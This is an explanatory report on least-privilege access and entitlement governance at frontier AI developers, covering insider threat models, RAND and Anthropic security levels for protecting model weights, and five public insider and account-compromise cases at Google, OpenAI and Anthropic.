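# Least-privilege access and entitlement governance for employees of frontier AI developers

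## What access governance is and what it protects at an AI developer

Access governance is the work of deciding who in an organization may use which computers, files and tools, recording those decisions, and withdrawing permissions that people no longer need. At frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, the main asset it protects is model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the staff who work on the model are best placed to take a copy.

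Most security guidance starts from least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it.

### Least privilege

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a widely used definition of least privilege in its catalog of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Control AC-6 requires an organization to allow only the authorized access that is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks." The control covers both users and programs acting for them, so a script that a researcher launches falls under the same rule as the researcher. NIST adds ten optional enhancements. Under one, administrators use an ordinary account for ordinary work and keep the powerful account for security tasks. Under another, the organization periodically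 checks whether people still need their privileges.

NIST requires periodic reviews but lets each organization decide how often to do them, and its catalog leaves many other values open in the same way. FedRAMP, a US government program, sets some of these values for cloud services sold to federal agencies. For example, its *Access Control* page, which follows the catalog as of May 2026, applies the ordinary-account rule to all security functions. A private AI developer picks its own values. One company can meet the review requirement with weekly reviews and another with yearly ones, so a bare claim to follow NIST is little evidence of how strict a company is.

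The principle of least privilege is about half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed it among eight principles for designing secure systems: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Its primary purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error, though it also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. They paired it with a default of no access. When a system grants permission explicitly, a mistake tends to lock out someone who then complains, whereas a mistake in a list of who must stay out tends to let someone in unnoticed. They also recognized that an intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user of the computer system," a difficulty that runs through this whole subject.

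### One researcher, from hiring to departure

Suppose a developer hires a researcher to work on training methods. On her first day, the company creates an identity for her, a record in its systems that represents only her. Saltzer and Schroeder called such an entity a principal and treated it as the unit of accountability. When several people share an account, the log shows which account acted but not who was using it. NIST lists shared accounts among the types an organization may wish to prohibit.

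When an employee logs in, the system checks that she is the person the identity belongs to, which is called authentication. A password alone is weak evidence because a fake login page can capture it. The *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and advises against credentials that never expire.

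Authorization determines what an employee may do once the system knows who she is. Each specific permission, such as the right to read one storage bucket or start jobs on one cluster, is an entitlement. She may need dozens, and granting them one at a time is slow, so the company gives her a role, which is a standard bundle of entitlements tied to her job function. NIST points out that if a role includes more permissions than the job requires, everyone with that role gets the extra permissions. The company can also decide each request based on attributes such as her project, the action, the time of day and the sensitivity of the file.

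Some of her entitlements are standing access, which she holds all the time. Others are just-in-time access, which she gets only after a person or an automated system approves her request, and which expires automatically. If she needs to open one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) for four hours in a 30-day month, standing access leaves it open to her account for all 720 hours, while just-in-time access limits this to four. With just-in-time access, a thief who gets into her account at a random moment has a 1 in 180 chance of finding the checkpoint available, but she has no added protection during those four hours.

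A year later she moves to a team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. She gets new entitlements for the job and keeps the old ones until somebody removes them. An access review is a routine check for entitlements she no longer needs, in which a manager or system owner confirms or removes each one. The reviewer has to know what each entitlement opens, which is hard when the list consists of storage bucket names.

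When she eventually resigns, the company offboards her by ending all her access, recovering her equipment and replacing any secrets she shared with colleagues. Deleting an entitlement does not always end access at once. NIST notes that in some systems, removing a person from a group takes effect only when that person next tries to open a file. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described the dilemma behind this: cutting off someone who is using a file may severely disrupt their work, but letting them finish leaves sensitive data in their hands.

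Entitlement governance is the set of rules and systems a company uses to carry out all these steps for every employee and every program. It needs a record of what access each one holds. The Frontier Model Forum lists accurate and current records of employees' credentials and permissions among its measures against insider threats.

### Separation of duties

An engineer who runs the permission system may have no entitlement to read the model weights, but she can grant herself one. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the general problem by asking whether an invented user, O'Hara, could get at file X in any way. Answering that requires checking whether he has access, whether he can change the list of people who do, whether he can change who is allowed to edit that list, and so on up the chain. An inventory of entitlements that lists only direct access will understate what administrators can reach.

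Separation of duties addresses this by splitting a sensitive process among several people. NIST covers it in control AC-5, where one example matches the engineer's case: the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. At an AI developer, a researcher might request a checkpoint, the model's owner approve the request, a platform engineer run the system that enforces the decision, and a security analyst hold the logs. The platform engineer could still grant herself access, but she could not erase the evidence. Two people who collude can defeat the arrangement, and NIST claims only that it reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion." Two-party control, a related rule, requires a second person's approval for a single act, such as opening the weights.

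### What a developer has to protect

Access governance protects against more than theft. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorized reading, modification and denial of use. An AI developer is exposed to all three, since someone could copy the weights, plant a change in the training code, or bring down a cluster during a training run.

Developers publish little about which employees can access what, so the right-hand column below describes the usual division of labor in building large models rather than any particular company.

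| Asset | What it is | Who usually works with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | The finished model's learned numbers, and copies saved during training | Researchers who train and adjust models; engineers who run them for customers |
| Models without safeguards | Versions that lack safety training, or that run with filters switched off | Safety researchers and testers looking for dangerous capabilities |
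| Training code | Programs that prepare data and run the training process | Most researchers and many engineers |
| Algorithmic insights | Know-how about training and running models, held in code, documents, messages and people's heads | Nearly all technical staff |
| Secrets | Passwords, encryption keys and access tokens | Infrastructure and security engineers; automated software |
| Clusters | Large groups of chips and servers | Infrastructure engineers, who administer them; researchers, who submit jobs |

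These assets need different limits. A secret matters because of what it opens, so a token left in a shared code repository can let someone bypass restrictions elsewhere. An employee can do harm with a model that lacks safeguards just by asking it questions, so the company has to control use of the model as well as possession of it.

Algorithmic insights are the hardest to confine. The US research organization RAND (2024) explains why in a report on protecting weights from theft. A model's architecture (its structure before training begins) contains much less information than its weights, and an engineer can leave with it memorized. Many more people also need to know it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run faster. Least privilege can limit who learns a technique, but it can't stop someone who already knows it from sharing it.

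### Why weights differ from other secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of nearly everything the developer spent to make it. RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and the algorithmic work. A rival reproducing such a model from scratch needs all of those inputs, while a thief with the weights needs only the architecture, which might be inferred from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running one at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), so GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures date from 2024 and will have shifted since, but making a model costs so much more than using a stolen one that the argument doesn't depend on the exact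 numbers.

Frontier weights are valuable but compact. When RAND wrote, they took up terabytes, which fit on ordinary disks. Transferring two terabytes would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and under half an hour over a ten-gigabit one. RAND still considers the size an advantage for the defender, since a transfer that large is easier to monitor or prevent than the instant theft of a password.

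Copying model weights also leaves the original intact, so nobody discovers the theft by finding something missing. Discovering it would not help much anyway. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that systems that reveal a breach instead of preventing it can work when the owner is able to make the stolen information worthless. For example, an army can change a plan the enemy has seen, and a company can change a stolen password. A developer can't do this with stolen weights, because training a new model does nothing to the copy of the old one. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

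Model weights are harder to lock away than other secrets of comparable value, which can sit in a vault that a few people open a few times a year. Researchers load the weights to adjust and study the model, and a commercial service needs them online around the clock, so the people who could take the file often have a legitimate reason to work with it every day. RAND proposes separating the use of weights from the ability to copy them. Most work does not require free access to the whole file, and software placed between employees and the weights can let employees use them while making them harder to copy.

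### Four kinds of insider

The *Insider Threat Mitigation* page of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them, which includes former employees. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the agency's revised guide adds material on artificial intelligence, access control and employees who leave involuntarily. For frontier AI, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier companies, and found general agreement that insiders are a significant source of risk, though this finding rests on informed opinion rather than a count of incidents.

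Least privilege helps against some insiders far more than others.

Access governance does the most to reduce the risk from careless insiders. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the policy and ignores it, from accidents, and gives losing a portable storage device as an example of negligence. Employees who cannot download model weights cannot lose them this way. For the same reason, a RAND table of controls includes keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices.

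Least privilege limits what an impersonated insider, meaning an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, can access. It does not prevent the takeover, which is the job of authentication. If the account has few standing permissions, the attacker must request more to reach anything else, and each request creates a record and gives a colleague a chance to ask why.

Least privilege is less effective against malicious insiders. It keeps them away from whatever their job does not require and reduces the number of employees who could steal the model weights, but it cannot stop someone from misusing access that the job does require. Under a common arrangement that NIST calls discretionary access control, a person with permission to read information is free to pass it on. Stopping that takes other measures, such as interfaces that resist copying or logs that someone reviews.

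Coerced insiders have the same access as malicious ones but may not want to misuse it. RAND lists extortion, bribery and placing a candidate in a job at the company among the ways an attacker might reach model weights. Least privilege helps against coercion partly by making employees less useful to threaten, because an attacker gains less from pressuring someone who can't open anything important or can't do so without a colleague's approval.

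A commentary in Security Magazine observes that once someone is using legitimate credentials, it is very difficult to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. Least privilege helps in all three cases because it limits what the account can reach, whoever is using it and whatever they intend. By itself, it is a modest defense. RAND calls for least privilege at the lowest of its five security levels, but does not include insiders among the attackers to be stopped until the third.

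Tight limits can also weaken security. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their eight principles so that people would apply protections routinely and correctly. A researcher who waits two days for a file she needs this afternoon has a reason to borrow a colleague's login, or to keep her own copy in a less protected place next time. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes by which attackers reach weights.

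## What insiders and stolen employee accounts have done at AI companies

Five public cases show, or allege, what people have done with staff access at frontier AI developers. Two concern employees: Linwei Ding of Google, whom a jury convicted in January 2026, and Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI, who has pleaded not guilty. In the other three, outsiders reached systems meant for staff, twice at OpenAI and once at Anthropic. Security firms carried out two of those three intrusions and reported them. The companies have not published their permission records, so any view about which access rule would have changed the outcome is an inference from the public facts.

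### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centers where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models they supported, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024).

According to the Justice Department's January 2026 press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The 2024 indictment alleged that he had avoided immediate detection by copying text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application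 on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

The stolen pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a specialized network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the trade secrets. Press reports give different totals because the department earlier counted files rather than pages. The first indictment cited over 500 files, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024), and the 2025 version cited more than 1,000 unique files, according to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

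Google noticed Ding's transfers only when he sent another batch of files to a personal account while he was in China, according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. Less than a week after the company asked him about that transfer, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. He resigned on December 26, 2023, nineteen months after the first upload. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as the chief executive of a Chinese company, as ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* reported. Surveillance footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office, which made him appear to be there while he was in China.

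Narrower access roles would probably have helped only in part. An engineer who writes data-center software has to read a lot about that software, but he may not have needed the details of chips and network cards, and restricting those might have reduced how much he took. Blocking file transfers from the company network to personal cloud accounts would have targeted the theft directly, but the block may have been hard to build because his personal account was with Google's own cloud service and the traffic may have looked ordinary. Google could also have compared badge records with the places from which his account logged in, but this would have worked only if he used the account from China during the months when his colleague was scanning his badge.

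This is the only one of the five cases that has gone through a trial. After 11 days in court, the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The verdict establishes that he stole the material to benefit China, but not that anyone there has built something with it. BNN Bloomberg noted that when prosecutors first charged him, they did not allege that he had given specific stolen data to either of his two Chinese companies. Google called the case an isolated incident.

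### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its product team, and his LinkedIn profile listed him as an engineering lead there. He had ordinary staff access to the offices and internal tools. Prosecutors say he was not authorized to enter the executive conference room at the center of the case or to attend meetings there.

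The criminal complaint accuses him of hiding an audio recorder in that room on about September 28, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. In a November 23 filing, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens that captured meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026." They said he appeared to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). A recorder hidden around September 28 cannot account for recordings from earlier in the month, so if the filing is right, he had some other means of recording. He may have made some of the files in meetings he was entitled to attend.

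Prosecutors also say he used an AI productivity tool for OpenAI staff to plan the recording. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the court documents, dates his queries from August 17 to September 16. In one, he asked where outside partners usually meet OpenAI employees, and in another, he asked for the day's list of meetings in a particular room. A Reuters investigation carried by NDTV reports that he used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune, mentions queries about HUMAIN, the Saudi state AI company, and access to a folder named "Saudi Gov Docs."

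The right fix depends on whether the tool gave him anything his own account could not already open, which is unclear. If it did, the tool had wider permissions than he did. If it did not, the weakness was in his own entitlements, and the tool only saved him time searching.

OpenAI personnel found the recorder behind the television on September 30, though it is also unclear what made them look there. The company says it used its own models to identify the device and the employee who had planted it. It then installed a camera in the room, which previously had none, and on October 5 the camera recorded Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television, according to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The same day, security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left in another room. The FBI arrested him on October 9, three days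 before he was due to fly one-way to Riyadh, CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported. The published account presents the month of queries as evidence gathered afterwards, with no sign that they set off an alarm at the time.

A lock that opened only for people with business in the room would have been the most effective defense against the recorder. "No authority to enter" describes a policy, and by the prosecution's account nothing at the door enforced it. Restricting who could look up executives' calendars and visitors would have made it harder to pick the room and the day. Neither restriction would stop an employee from recording a meeting he was invited to.

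All of this remains unproven. The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, but his lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* points out that the complaint does not establish that the Saudi government played any part. In mid-November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had stolen trade secrets or spied, but on November 24 one of them told the court that his computer contained trade-secret material. The judge released him on a $1 million bond that day and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge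 orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, though the defense plans to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

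### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging

By April 2023, an outsider had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, where employees discussed their work. How the intruder got in is not public. OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to every employee.

In 2023, an intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from discussions on an internal forum. Reuters' sources say the details concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, according to Vumetric's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024).

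OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to Digital Trends, it made that choice because the intruder had stolen no user or partner data and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, when the New York Times reported the breach, citing anonymous sources.

OpenAI's defense was that the intruder saw only what every employee could see. If so, details of GPT-4 worth stealing were visible to every employee, and the intruder could have reached them through any employee's account. OpenAI had no rule restricting technical discussion to project channels. With such a rule, what the intruder could read would have depended on whose account they had. The rule might also have slowed researchers who read each other's channels for ideas, which is presumably why the channels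 were open.

OpenAI has confirmed the breach, but information about its extent comes from the company and unnamed people. Because OpenAI never notified the FBI, the case did not get the kind of outside scrutiny that Ding's case got at trial.

### Hacktron AI and the accounts of OpenAI employees

On July 25, 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI took over the accounts that several OpenAI employees used for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who find and report flaws. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) describes how they started with the software behind OpenAI's public help forum and from there reached a weakness in OpenAI's own login system. The accounts were connected to other services, including Slack, email and GitHub, where the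 company keeps code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*.

The researchers used those connections to reach OpenAI's main internal code repository. As proof, they filed a harmless pull request (a proposal to change code). They say they then stopped, without studying or downloading the source code. The pull request shows that they could get into the repository and suggest changes. Such changes normally take effect only after a colleague accepts them, and the researchers did not test whether they could have altered the code without anyone's agreement.

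OpenAI seems to have learned of the intrusion from the researchers. It fixed the flaws within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500. The operation had taken less than 72 hours and cost under $3,000 in AI usage, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

Tighter entitlements would have helped only after the takeover, by limiting what the researchers could reach. When an employee links her chatbot account to the code repository and leaves the link in place, anyone who takes over the chatbot account also gets access to the repository. If the repository had required a fresh login, or if the link had expired at the end of each task, the researchers would probably have obtained little beyond some employees' chats, though chats with an internal assistant can also be sensitive.

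The facts are better established than in most breaches. The two sides agree on the outline, and OpenAI confirmed the incident, according to Newsit's *Ερευνητές «χάκαραν» την OpenAI με τη βοήθεια του Claude*. OpenAI and some of its current and former staff disagree about how much the shared repository reveals, but the company says it contains no model weights.

### Cathedral Systems and Anthropic

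In October 2026 Cathedral Systems, a security start-up a few months old, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. Its researchers had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software, without success. They then used AI agents to attack the sales and administrative software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found ways in in under 12 hours. It is unclear from the reports whether the agents used an employee's permissions or those of the connected software.

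The two companies describe the result differently. Cathedral says it could reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirms access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which it says held business contact details for some customers and partners and basic user account records. It says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its Claude models. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed the categories of data Cathedral listed. Both descriptions can be true, because a human resources system would be expected to hold salaries.

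Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. It is unclear from this how much the monitoring missed, and Anthropic complains that Cathedral never disclosed everything it had done. Infobae's point that detecting an intruder is not the same as stopping one is fair, given what Cathedral says it had already found.

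In this case, least privilege applies more to software than to people. A sales program connected to company systems needs an entitlement, just as an employee does, and it should reach only customer records. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better with its outside vendors. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic switched off the affected services until the vendors confirmed repairs.

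Anthropic has admitted the entry, but it and Cathedral dispute the extent. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke the rules of Anthropic's bounty program, while Cathedral says that it kept its access to a minimum. Both have something to gain, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, which makes an alarming report good advertising, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

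### What five cases can show

Five cases are enough to prove that employee access can be misused. One engineer uploaded confidential files for most of a year before his employer noticed, and outsiders have gotten into employees' accounts and read what those employees read. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report researchers' view that the Alfozan affair shows a need for tighter limits on what employees can see. The known facts are at least consistent with that view.

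The cases cannot show how often such incidents happen, or whether insiders are a bigger danger than hackers. There is no count of the employees who were tempted to misuse access but didn't have it. The cases also cannot show which controls work best, since nobody knows how the same events would have gone at a company with stricter rules.

The way the cases became public also skews the sample.

| Case | Earliest known or alleged activity | When the public learned | From whom |
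|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | May 2022 | March 2024 | Justice Department |
| OpenAI messaging | By April 2023 | July 2024 | The New York Times |
| Hacktron | July 2026 | September 2026 | Hacktron |
| Alfozan | August 2026 | October 2026 | Justice Department and OpenAI |
| Cathedral | By early October 2026 | Late October 2026 | The Washington Post, using Cathedral's report |

In four of the five cases, the news came from someone other than the company. In the Alfozan case, OpenAI made its statement as prosecutors unsealed their complaint. Apart from lawsuits, such as xAI's against a departing engineer, insider misuse tends to become public when a company identifies a culprit, calls the police, and has evidence that prosecutors can use. The two security firms are an even less representative sample of intruders, because they reported their findings to the companies, which a thief using the same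 flaws would not have done. Anthropic says it has no sign that anyone else exploited the flaws Cathedral found, but the reliability of that assurance depends on how complete its logs are.

The Hacktron, Alfozan and Cathedral incidents are little evidence that developers guard their model weights well, because as far as anyone has reported, none of them involved an attempt to take the weights. Infobae argues roughly that developers guard their weights well and their offices badly, writing that all three incidents were stopped by the protections around the models. But Hacktron's researchers say they stopped once they had proved their point, Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and the case against Alfozan concerns conversations.

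### Why the record would look the same after an undetected theft

None of the five cases establishes that anyone stole frontier weights. Leaks of the kind RAND counted have happened. In the best-known one, the weights of Meta's LLaMA spread over file-sharing networks in March 2023, soon after Meta had begun giving them to approved researchers. But that leak came from outside recipients, and it became known because whoever leaked the weights posted them publicly. A rival company or an intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret, and the developer might not notice the theft because it would still have the original.

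The lack of publicly reported weight thefts proves little, because outsiders do not know how often developers notice thefts or how often those thefts become public. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer has a 20 percent chance of noticing a theft, and a theft it notices has a 50 percent chance of becoming public. Each theft then has a 10 percent chance of becoming public, and the chance that three independent thefts all stay out of public view is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. In that case, the lack of reports would be very weak evidence that no such thefts had occurred. If developers noticed 95 percent of thefts and every one of those became public, the chance would fall to 1 in 8,000, and the lack of reports would be strong evidence that there had not been three thefts.

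In the summer of 2023, Google could apparently have said in good faith that it had no indication of an employee taking its AI secrets, although more than two thousand pages were already in Ding's personal account. OpenAI's statement about Alfozan is similarly limited to what the company has noticed so far. OpenAI could have made the same statement whether he had accessed nothing or had accessed something that it does not log.

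The Ding case is only partly comparable, because frontier model weights are far larger than the few thousand pages he took. That makes them harder to move unnoticed, but only if someone monitors the points where data can leave.

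## Deciding which insiders to defend against and how strictly

A developer can't tell whether its access rules are strict enough until it has decided whom they should stop. A rule that keeps a salesperson away from the model weights may not stop an engineer who maintains the servers that hold them, and stopping the engineer too will cost more and slow down more people. Security teams call this choice of opponents a threat model. Published threat models differ most in how they treat the developer's own staff.

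### RAND's five attackers

The usual standard is RAND's 2024 report, which ranks attackers by how much effort goes into an operation. A developer at each of the report's five security levels could probably stop the corresponding class of attacker and anyone weaker.

| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
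| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions running a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions running a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

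To work out what each class of attacker could do, RAND compiled 38 ways of getting at model weights. It included an attack if the researchers found evidence of its use against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. The experts then estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class, and revised their estimates over several rounds and at in-person workshops.

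The resulting scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Of the 32 people interviewed, only two were included as specialists in insider threats. RAND also describes its attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum, so a developer shouldn't give much weight to the exact boundaries between levels.

A scale based on people and money doesn't fit insiders well, because one employee who can already read the weights needs no budget to get the access a ten-person criminal gang is after. An intelligence service can also recruit or threaten her, giving the attacker both an insider's access and a state's resources. SL3 therefore covers employees acting alone or for criminals, but not those working for a government that badly wants the model.

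RAND's controls accumulate with each security level. Least privilege applies from SL1, and SL3, the first level that counts insiders among the attackers, adds copy-resistant interfaces for accessing the weights.

### Why fewer copies and fewer people come first

Two of RAND's top recommendations need no new technology: gathering all copies of a developer's weights onto a few monitored systems, and reducing the number of people authorized to open them.

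Gathering the copies of the weights is an early step because most other controls protect only a particular location. A developer can log every request to a storage system, cap how fast data leaves it and put a guard outside the building, but none of this protects a copy left on an old research cluster. A thief needs only one copy and will pick the least protected, so the developer can't tell how well protected its weights are until it knows where all the copies are.

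One reason to reduce the number of people with access is that the chance of at least one compromise rises with the number of accounts. Suppose each authorized account has an independent 1 percent chance per year of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised in a year is just under 10 percent with ten accounts, about 40 percent with 50, and over 99 percent with 500. The same calculation applies to the chance that at least one authorized person is dishonest or being blackmailed. The 1 percent figure is invented, and real risks aren't independent, since one phishing campaign can catch several colleagues. But under any similar assumptions, a developer with hundreds of authorized people has to plan for at least one of them being compromised or dishonest.

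When fewer people have access, the company can also check each of them more carefully, and a reviewer can realistically read the logs. But the few who remain become more obvious targets, and they have to do or approve the work that everyone else used to do for themselves.

### Anthropic's line through its own staff

When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it specified which employees it was and wasn't committed to defending against. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections it had promised for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Claude Opus 4 was that capable, but it couldn't rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

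According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the security measures had to withstand hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups, and "basic insiders." Sophisticated insiders, insiders compromised by a state, and nation-state attackers were out of scope.

Anthropic defines a basic insider as one who "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights." A sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems.

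The names "basic" and "sophisticated" are misleading, because they classify insiders by whether they can get or request access to the machines that run the models, not by skill. A brilliant hacker in the finance department is a basic insider if she has no route to those machines, while a junior researcher who has never broken into anything is a sophisticated insider if he can fill in a form asking for four hours on one of them. As the definition is worded, he qualifies even if every request is refused.

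This makes the promise depend on the company's own entitlements. If 50 people can request access, Anthropic has excluded 50 people, and it could exclude every engineer without changing its policy by opening the request form to all of them. An outsider would therefore first want to know how many people are in each group, which the definitions don't include.

It also means that two-party control, Anthropic's best-known safeguard for the weights, mostly applies to people Anthropic has not committed to defend against, since anyone who can request access through it is by definition a sophisticated insider. Anthropic presents the control mainly as a way to make one compromised account less likely to expose the weights. This fits the threat model, which includes a criminal group that hijacks a researcher's account but not the researcher herself. To defend against hackers as promised, Anthropic has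 to restrict what its most trusted accounts can do, and those restrictions also give some protection against the people who hold those accounts.

#### How the exclusion arrived

The exclusion was new in May 2025. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to model capabilities, listed "internal employees" among the groups that ASL-3 security had to stop (Anthropic, 2024). Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept the same list in its main text but distinguished basic from sophisticated insiders in a footnote to "internal employees", so a reader comparing only the main texts would have seen no change in who was in scope.

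Anthropic said it left out states that target it specifically because it expected testing to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Presumably, a government able to mount such an operation has its own weapons experts. This reasoning doesn't apply to sophisticated insiders. A researcher who copies the weights could sell them to a terrorist group or post them online, making them available to the people with basic technical training whom the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop from misusing the model. Anthropic more likely excluded these insiders because it is hard to stop people whose jobs involve the weights. In the footnote, Anthropic commits to strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepares for higher security levels.

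Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 both cover cybercrime syndicates, but ASL-3 covers only some of the insiders that SL3 covers. The two levels share a number but belong to separate scales, and Anthropic cited RAND's report as guidance to align with "where appropriate" rather than as a target.

Both also deal almost only with the theft of weights. The ASL-3 commitment would not have covered the chip and software designs that Linwei Ding took from Google, whatever kind of insider he was, although Anthropic says its wider security program covers other intellectual property.

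Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3 in February 2026. The May 2025 definitions are evidence of what it promised for Claude Opus 4, but citing them as its current commitment would require checking the newer text.

### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

Anthropic's models run partly in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Critics of the ASL-3 commitment have argued that Anthropic breaks the commitment by running its models there.

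The critics start from Anthropic's promise to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. Suppose an executive at one of the cloud companies told such a team to take Claude's weights. The team could physically reach the machines that hold them, and with the executive's backing it could alter the access logs or redirect a server. Given unlimited time with the hardware, it could probably extract the weights. The critics say the promise's exclusion for sophisticated insiders doesn't cover this attack, because an Amazon technician is not an Anthropic insider. They say the separate exclusion for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources doesn't cover it either, because the attack would depend more on physical access than on rare hacking skills.

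Defenders of the policy reply that the threat is out of scope. They count anyone with authorized access as an insider, regardless of employer, and CISA's definition can be read that way. A cloud employee with access to systems that process the weights would then be a sophisticated insider, which Anthropic has said it doesn't promise to stop. They also doubt that a cloud company would risk its business by stealing from a customer, and point out that the large providers design their servers so that their own staff can't read customers' data.

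The text supports the critics' reading of "insider", though not conclusively. The scope list refers to internal employees, and the footnote defining the two kinds of insider is attached to that phrase. Corporate espionage teams are a separate item on the list, with no exception for teams at companies that host the model. A separate provision on hosting partners requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the same criteria in a partner's environment. Anthropic requires those partners to have role-based access, audit logs and insider threat protections of their own. Requiring protections against people who were already out of scope would be odd, although the requirement would still make sense for partner employees with no access to the relevant machines.

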